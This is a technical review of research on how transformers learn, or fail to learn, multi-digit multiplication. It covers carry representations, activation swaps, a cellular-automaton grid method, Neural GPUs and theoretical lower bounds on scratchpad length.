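### The carry as an angle

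In the trained model's embeddings, the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle in order of size, with the space near the centre. After the fourth layer, the states in the slot for column 3 (the thousands) form a ring, and the carry-in determines where on the ring a state lies, so questions with carry-ins of 5 and 20 have states at different angles. After the sixth and last layer, the ring is gone and the states group by answer digit.

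Satariyan and colleagues first noticed the ring when they sorted products by their number of carries. Each slot's states formed only a short arc for products with no carries, such as 1021 × 1022, but a nearly closed ring for products with seven, such as 5176 × 9739. The code is the same in both groups, but products with many carries have more distinct carry values and so fill more of the ring. The low columns, whose carry-in takes few values, form only arcs even in products with many carries.

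The plots of the ring come from one seed. They show that the carry-in and the state vary together, but not whether the model uses the carry information when it picks a digit.

### Swapping one carry for another

To test this, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the state at one position with the state from another product with a different carry-in. They paired products by column sum, and the match was exact in 90 to 96% of cases. Suppose that column 3 has a sum of 94 and a carry-in of 10, which gives 104 and the digit 4. If the replacement comes from a product with the same sum but a carry-in of 5, the model should write 9, because 94 + 5 is 99.

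The matching is essential. Without it, replacing a state with the average of all states that had the other carry-in produced the predicted digit only about 10% of the time in column 4, compared with 85 to 95% for matched pairs. (Both tests replaced the states in all layers.)

For column 3, with carry-ins of 10 and 5, the effect grew from layer to layer:

| State replaced after | Digits that changed as predicted |
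|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | 5 to 11%, spread over question and answer positions |
| Layer 3 | 46%, at the column's own slot |
| Layer 4 | 67%, at the column's own slot |
| Layer 5 | 84%, at the column's own slot |

From layer 3 onwards, replacing the state at any other position had almost no effect. The 84% result after layer 5 is good evidence that the model takes the carry information from the slot, because the last layer can still read the rest of the text. A swap after layer 6 would not be evidence of this, because the state there fixes the output directly.

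Satariyan and colleagues then tested a range of carry differences. If the new carry-in is smaller by 3, for instance, the answer digit should drop by 3, wrapping from 0 to 9 if necessary. The digit shifted by the predicted amount almost every time in columns 1, 2, 3 and 7, including 95 to 100% of the time in column 3. The column 3 rate is higher than the 84% in the table, perhaps because the new test measures the shift from the model's previous answer digit, which may have been wrong. A difference of 10 can't test this, because it leaves the last digit unchanged.

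The matched swaps cannot show whether the slot holds the carry-in or the running column value (the column sum plus the carry-in). Both products have a column sum of 94, so the model would write 9 whether the slot held the carry-in of 5 or the running value of 99. A replacement from a product with a column sum of 91 and a carry-in of 5 would distinguish them. The model should still write 9 if the slot holds only the carry-in, but 6 if it holds the running value, which is now 96. The order of the states around the ring favours the carry-in, but a state can hold both quantities in different directions.

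The swaps also replace the whole state, so they don't show that later layers use the angle. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that a model's representations can lie on a curve that it doesn't rely on for a task. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, was asked which of two numbers is larger, its number representations lay on a curve, but the comparison relied on a single straight direction for each number. A more specific test of the ring would change only a state's angle.

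### Carries that arrive from the neighbouring slot

The carry takes different routes in different columns. With all three seeds, swaps at the column's own slot reached their full effect by the second layer in columns 1 and 7 (78% in column 1 and 100% in column 7). Column 1 receives its carry from a single partial product. Column 7 has no partial products, so its digit is just the carry, which is usually determined by the leading digits of the two numbers.

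Swaps at column 4's own slot had no effect through layer 4, but swaps at column 5's slot after layers 3 and 4 changed column 4's digit as predicted in 36 to 39% of cases. Column 5 also depends on the carry into column 4, because that carry affects how much column 4 carries into column 5. The model writes the highest digit first, so column 5's slot comes before column 4's, and the model can read the result from there when it computes column 4. Satariyan and colleagues report the same kind of relay for column 5.

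After layer 5, a swap at column 4's own slot changed the digit as predicted in only 15% of cases. The last layer may read the carry from the neighbouring slot, or several positions may each hold part of it, so that no single swap is enough. The heads that move the carry have not been identified.

### From the outside in, with errors of one

With all three seeds, the spaced model learned the columns from both ends towards the middle: first 0 and 7, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Satariyan and colleagues explain this by the number of digit pairs in each column, but they count one pair for column 7 and four for column 4, and the correct counts are zero and three. The corrected counts still make the middle columns the hardest, but they don't predict such a symmetrical order. The leading digits also help with the high columns, because they give a good estimate of the product's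 size. The two-layer model with the auxiliary loss, which wrote the units first, learned column 5 last.

Most errors that remained after training were in columns 3 and 4, and the wrong digit was almost always off by one. These columns require the most precision. The running column value can reach 350 in column 3 but only 99 in column 6, and an error of 1 makes the digit wrong in either column.

Satariyan and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may get the carry wrong by 1, or it may get the carry right and slip to the next digit on the circle of digits. (The prism would make a different prediction. Neighbouring digits are on opposite faces, so a small slip along one face would confuse 2 with 6 or 8.)

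Work on addition suggests how the carry could be off by one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, a weighted sum of the lower columns, and then rounds it down. A small error in the estimate changes the carry only when the estimate is near a whole number, and the model's mistakes were concentrated there.

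The same idea applies to multiplication. In 3719 × 3349, the unrounded carry into the hundreds is 5.31, which is safely above 5. If it were 5.98, a slight overestimate would turn the carry into 6. Sorting the spaced model's errors by the fractional part of the unrounded carry could help decide between the two explanations, because slips on the circle of digits should not depend on it.

### How the two accounts fit together

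Bai and colleagues mainly explain how a network brings the right digits together, while Satariyan and colleagues mainly explain where a network keeps the carry. The two accounts could describe different stages of one method, but the networks differ in depth, digit order and training. Nobody has looked for the ring in Bai's network or the storage tree in Satariyan's.

| Stage | Two-layer model, steps removed | Six-layer model, spaces between digits |
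|---|---|---|
| Collecting digit pairs | Attention patterns | No account |
| Multiplying a pair | No account | No account |
| Holding the carry or running column value | Linear probes | Ring in the states; matched swaps |
| Moving the carry between positions | No account | Matched swaps; heads unknown |
| Turning the total into a digit | Prism in the final states | States group by digit in the last layer |

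Only the swaps in the right-hand column intervene on internal states. The digit changes in the two-layer model intervened on the question, so they test which inputs matter, not which internal steps the network takes. Training with the auxiliary loss showed that pushing a new network towards running column values helps it learn, but not that the model trained with disappearing steps relies on the values a probe can read from it.

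Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, give a reason to be strict about this difference. They studied two-digit arithmetic in three large language models and checked four things about each quantity: whether a probe can read it, what shape its states form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on the shape. Only 46 of 1,330 cases met all four criteria. In 81% of the cases, the shape seemed to come from a related quantity. In 23 × 17, for instance, the product of the units digits is 21, which fixes both the last digit of the answer and the carry, so a probe for one may be reading the other.

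By these criteria, the carry ring has a clear shape from which a quantity can be read, and the swaps show that the output depends on the states that form the ring. It is less certain that the ring represents the carry-in, because it may instead represent the running column value. For the stored pairs and the digit prism, the evidence so far covers only the first two criteria.

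## Competing explanations of why answer-only multiplication fails

Training on questions and answers alone usually fails to produce the circuits found in successful models, and those circuits don't explain why. Researchers have blamed the training process, a lack of both depth and easy examples, the lack of a free position in the text, and the practice of giving a transformer the numbers as a line of digits.

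### Distant digits that training does not find

Bai and colleagues argue that training settles on a poor solution before it discovers which distant digits matter. Column 3 of a four-digit product shows why this is plausible. Someone who knows the carry-in and three of the four partial products can guess the answer digit correctly about 27% of the time by assuming the missing product ends in 0, as 27 of the 100 products of two digits do. With two partial products missing, this falls to about 15%, not much better than the 10% from random guessing. A network that has found half of the relevant digits therefore gains very little accuracy, which gives it little guidance towards the rest.

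If this explanation is right, a larger network should not help, but a training signal that makes the distant digits useful earlier should let even a small one learn the task. Both predictions held. The 12-layer model got 80% of digits right, compared with 81% for the two-layer model, while the auxiliary loss brought the two-layer model to 99% exact match.

Models that learned from answers alone are harder to explain. It is especially hard to explain why adding spaces raised accuracy from 1% to as much as 89%, because a space contains no information about distant digits and each answer digit still depends on the same question digits. Bai and colleagues describe where training stalls, but not why it stalls in one format and succeeds in another.

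### Missing depth and missing practice

Qiu and colleagues think that a network needs more layers to hold its intermediate results and more easy examples to learn the separate steps. One of their tests supports the second point. A model trained on products of two five-digit numbers also did badly when the multiplier had a single digit, so it had not learned to compute even one row of a long multiplication.

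Shen and colleagues provide independent support. They padded both factors with zeros to the same length, reversed the answers and trained on 300,000 products of mixed lengths. When one factor had 12 digits and the other had between 1 and 15, the model got 99 to 100% of the products right. When the training data included factors of up to 20 digits, the model did poorly on the longest ones. After padding, a short factor is mostly zeros, much like the multipliers in the easy examples of Qiu and colleagues.

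Depth can't be the main problem at four digits, since two layers were enough once Bai and colleagues changed the training, and 12 layers failed without that change. A lack of easy examples is a better explanation, but *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* provides some evidence against it. Its training data included many products with few carries, which tend to be easy, yet the format without spaces reached only 1% accuracy. But those products do not isolate single rows, so the kind of easy example may matter. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 study also leaves open whether depth and reversal are enough without easy examples.

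### A position with nothing else to do

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that without spaces the network has no position free to prepare the carry, since every position also has to represent a digit. In support, they swapped carry states between products and found that the model uses carry information held at the spaces.

If this explanation is right, spaces in the answer should be enough, spaces only in the question should not help, and another filler symbol should work equally well. Satariyan and colleagues list such tests as future work. Until someone runs them, the benefit has at least two other possible explanations. Spaces nearly double the number of positions, which gives the network more room to calculate, and they may also make the columns easier to line up.

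A free position is not always necessary. The successful models of Bai, Qiu, Shen and their colleagues had no spaces between answer digits. Most of these models wrote the units first. The spaced model wrote the highest digit first and had to work out carries in advance, which may be why a free position helped it so much. But even in the plain format, the 12-layer model of Qiu and colleagues reached 79.1% without spaces.

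### Long multiplication on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, March 2026) argues, more radically, that long-range dependencies in multiplication appear only because researchers write the numbers in one line and use a network that processes them in a fixed number of layers. School multiplication consists of small steps, each involving only neighbouring digits. Wei calls a long-range dependency a "mirage" if it disappears under another combination of layout and architecture that also gives a simpler rule and better generalization.

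To construct such a combination, Wei places two *n*-bit binary numbers on a grid with 2*n* rows and *n* columns. In the upper *n* rows, the cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the partial product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, which belongs in binary place *i* + *j*. The lower *n* rows start with zeros. Moving a partial product one cell down and one cell to the left keeps the sum of its row and column the same, so it can slide diagonally to the left edge without changing its place. Row *k* of the left edge then collects everything that belongs in place *k*.

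The grid changes in steps. In each step:

- Every value away from the left edge moves one cell down and one cell to the left.
- Every value *v* on the left edge leaves *v* mod 2 in its cell and passes ⌊*v*/2⌋ to the cell below as a carry.

For 5 × 7, which is 101 × 111 in binary, the top three rows of the grid start as 1 1 1, 0 0 0 and 1 1 1, and the other three contain zeros.

| Step | Left edge, units first | 1s still on their way to the edge |
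|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 1 2 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 2 1 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 2 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 |

After two steps, all the partial products have arrived and one place contains a 2. Its carry then travels one place per step. The result is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35, and a sixth step changes nothing.

### A rule with 321 parameters

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to learn this rule. This is a small network that computes the next value of each cell from that cell and its eight neighbours, then repeats the process on the new grid. For each cell, it receives the value *v* and cos(π*v*), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. After each step, the program rounds the results to whole numbers, which prevents small errors from building up.

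For each training example, Wei chose two numbers of 2 to 6 bits, ran the correct rule for a random number of steps and trained the network to predict the next state. The network learned to do this perfectly within about 4,000 training steps, and training took 15 seconds. The automaton then got every tested product right, with factors of up to 4,096 bits (over 1,200 decimal digits). The largest products took 4,106 steps. All ten random seeds succeeded with 321 parameters, nine with 161, and three with 81.

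Wei tested only 50 pairs at each length above 16 bits, so the error rate at those lengths could be as high as 7%. The rule itself gives a better reason to expect exact results. A cell on the left edge can contain at most its own remainder of 1, a carry of 1 and an arriving 1, so its value never exceeds 3. All other cells contain 0 or 1. There are therefore only several thousand different neighbourhoods the network could be given, however long the numbers are, and one could check its output on all of them. If every output is correct, the network can multiply numbers of any length.

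### What the grid and the training supply

Wei's network had a much easier task than a transformer trained on answers alone. The grid contains every partial product before the network starts. The second input, cos(π*v*), also makes carrying easier to compute, because the remainder and the carry are both simple weighted sums of the two inputs. The remainder is (1 − cos(π*v*))/2, and the carry is half of what is left after subtracting the remainder from *v*. Training also gave the network the correct result of every step, while answer-only training gives only the final result.

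Wei therefore changed the layout, architecture, input encoding and training signal all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Using binary numbers also makes the task easier, because the only nonzero product of two digits is 1 × 1. Wei acknowledges that decimal partial products, which go up to 81, may need a more elaborate encoding.

However, partial products alone are not always enough. Kasliwal's small transformers often wrote the partial products correctly but could not add them, and two of the training runs scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication.

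Wei also trained five other networks on the same grid with the same kind of step-by-step training: three transformers, a pointwise network that sees only one cell at a time, and Mamba, which processes the cells in sequence. He reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly, but when they had to apply their rule repeatedly, they got no products right beyond the trained lengths. He says the transformers failed because softmax distributes attention differently on larger grids, so patterns learned on small grids stop working.

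This comparison is flawed because neither the pointwise network nor the transformer that Wei trained without position information can determine what is about to arrive from a neighbouring cell. Both had perfect single-step scores even though they can't represent the rule, so the single-step test must have missed some errors. This may be because about three quarters of the training states were already final and needed no change. The two transformers with position information are a fairer test, but they trained for 10,000 steps and the automaton trained for 30,000.

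Wei's transformers failed on numbers longer than those in training, while the answer-only models of Bai and colleagues failed at the length they had trained on. When Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written steps, a two-layer transformer learned four-digit multiplication with the digits written in an ordinary line, so the layout and the fixed number of layers can't fully explain the failure at that length.

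Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a long-range dependency. For Bai and colleagues, it means that an answer digit depends on distant question digits, which is true in any layout. For Wei, it means that the network has to reach those digits in a single step. The automaton avoids this by moving information one cell at a time, but it needs thousands of steps.

### Local rules learned from answers alone

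Earlier work supports Wei on one important point, since networks that repeat a local rule can learn multiplication without a grid of partial products or correct intermediate states. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network that repeatedly applies the same small operations to neighbouring cells, with more repetitions for longer inputs. The network read two binary numbers in one line and trained only on questions and final answers, with factors of up to 20 bits. The best models made no errors in tests with factors of up to 2,000 bits.

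Training was difficult, though. Kaiser and Sutskever started with short numbers and moved to longer ones as the model improved. They also let different steps use different weights at first, then gradually forced the weights to match. Out of 729 training runs, usually only a few produced a model that worked at 2,000 bits, and none learned long decimal multiplication.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, got decimal multiplication to work by training first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10, which fits the idea that a network needs to train on easier problems first. They also found that writing one number directly above the other helped with addition but made multiplication harder to learn, so aligning matching digits does not always help.

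These networks could do well on random numbers without having learned an exact rule. One model had an error rate below 1% on random products of 100-digit numbers, but it got 38 of the 100 possible products of single digits wrong when Price and colleagues put long rows of zeros in front of the digits. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training much more reliable. All their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than the training inputs, and their network also learned decimal multiplication, with each digit written in binary.

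Cho and Cha applied some of the same ideas to a transformer, training it to write the product of the first number with each digit of the second, then add the resulting rows. Each token had three position labels that helped the model find matching digits in the question and the rows. These labels give the model some of the position information a grid would, but it was also trained on written steps, so this experiment can't separate the effect of layout from that of supervision either.

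### What theory rules out

Multiplication can be done in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the numbers are. It belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Transformers that answer directly are also limited to TC⁰ under standard assumptions, so multiplication is not one of the problems believed to be beyond them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that transformers can represent multiplication if their numerical precision is unlimited, but not if it is fixed.

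Amiri and colleagues suggest another reason why the middle digits are hard to learn. They count how many single-bit changes to a question would change a given answer bit, and average this over all questions. This average sensitivity is high for the middle bits of a product but low for every bit of a sum. Earlier work by two of them showed that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions of long inputs only with finely balanced weights, where a small change greatly increases the loss. Such weights are hard to find through training. In experiments by Amiri and colleagues with binary numbers of up to 16 bits, two-layer models without written steps had the most trouble with the middle bits.

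Their main theorem is about hard attention, in which a head reads only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over positions:

weight(*t*, *s*) = 1 if *s* has the highest score for *t*, and 0 otherwise

Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads needs a number of scratchpad tokens at least proportional to *N* to compute the middle bit of the product of two *N*-bit numbers. With fewer tokens, one could set some input bits to values that draw every head's attention and so fix the output, while leaving most of the other bits free. But those free bits can still change the middle bit of the product, so the model would sometimes be wrong.

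This theorem covers only the worst case and a single bit. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (Baliga and Kim, November 2026) extends the limit to complete products of random numbers. Their result allows each head to read up to a fixed number of positions. For large enough *N*, a model that writes at most *c*₀*N* scratchpad tokens gives the exact product with probability at most e^(−*c*₁*N*), where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are positive constants. This holds in binary and decimal and for both digit orders, so reversing the answer doesn't avoid the limit. Baliga and Kim also constructed a one-layer model that multiplies using a number of scratchpad tokens proportional to *N*, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

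Baliga and Kim found a counterexample to a lemma that Amiri and colleagues used in their argument about complete products. The theorem about the middle bit still holds because it has a separate proof.

These limits do not cover ordinary transformers, because a softmax head can combine information from all the digits at once. Baliga and Kim even describe a softmax model with carefully chosen rounding that multiplies with about *N*/log log *N* scratchpad tokens, which grows more slowly than *N*. (If noise disturbs the output of each head, the number again has to grow in proportion to *N*.)

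The limits also reveal very little about short numbers. For a one-layer model with one hard-attention head, the explicit version of the theorem applies only above 8,192 bits. Just above that length, it shows only that a model with two scratchpad tokens can't succeed more than about 6% of the time. A sharper calculation for 1,000-bit numbers gives a limit of 3.2% with one token, but those numbers are still far longer than four-digit decimal numbers, which have at most 14 bits.

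Such theorems limit what a network can represent, so they could not explain the failure at four digits. The two-layer transformer of Bai and colleagues multiplies four-digit numbers without writing any steps, so a solution exists that answer-only training does not find.

### Explanations against experiments

In this table, "against" means a result counts against an explanation as the only cause of the failure, and a dash means the result doesn't clearly favour either side.

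| Result | Training stalls | Too little depth | Too few easy examples | No free position | Layout and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, steps removed or auxiliary loss: 99 to 100% | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| 12 layers, answers only: about 1% | For | Against | – | – | – |
| Depth, reversal and easy examples: 99.9% | – | For | For | Against | Against |
| Mixed lengths, padding and reversal: 99 to 100% at 12 digits | – | – | For | Against | Against |
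| Spaces between digits: up to 89%, against 1% without | – | Against | Against | For | Against |
| Automaton on the grid: exact in tests up to 4,096 bits | – | – | – | – | For |
| Neural GPU, numbers in one line, answers only | – | – | For | – | For the architecture, against the layout |

The stalled-training explanation has no evidence listed against it, partly because it predicts less than the others. It doesn't specify which changes will let training progress again. Easy examples, spaces and extra layers could all overcome the same obstacle, in which case the explanations are compatible.

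Nobody has tested the remedies together under the same conditions. A suitable experiment would train every combination of two formats (with and without spaces), three depths, two data mixes (uniform and with easy examples) and two losses (with and without the auxiliary term). That makes 24 combinations, or 120 runs with five seeds each, which is feasible for networks of a few million parameters. Testing both digit orders would double the number of runs. If the auxiliary loss made spaces and easy examples unnecessary, all three would probably be removing the same obstacle. If each remedy still helped when the others were present, there would probably be several obstacles.

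Smaller experiments could test the individual explanations. To check whether the stalled network is at a true local optimum, one could measure its gradient over the whole training set and see whether any small change to the weights lowers the loss. To test Wei's argument, one could train the automaton on final answers alone, and give an ordinary transformer all the partial products while still asking only for the answer. If the transformer still failed, its main difficulty would be adding the partial products and carrying, rather than finding and multiplying the right digits.
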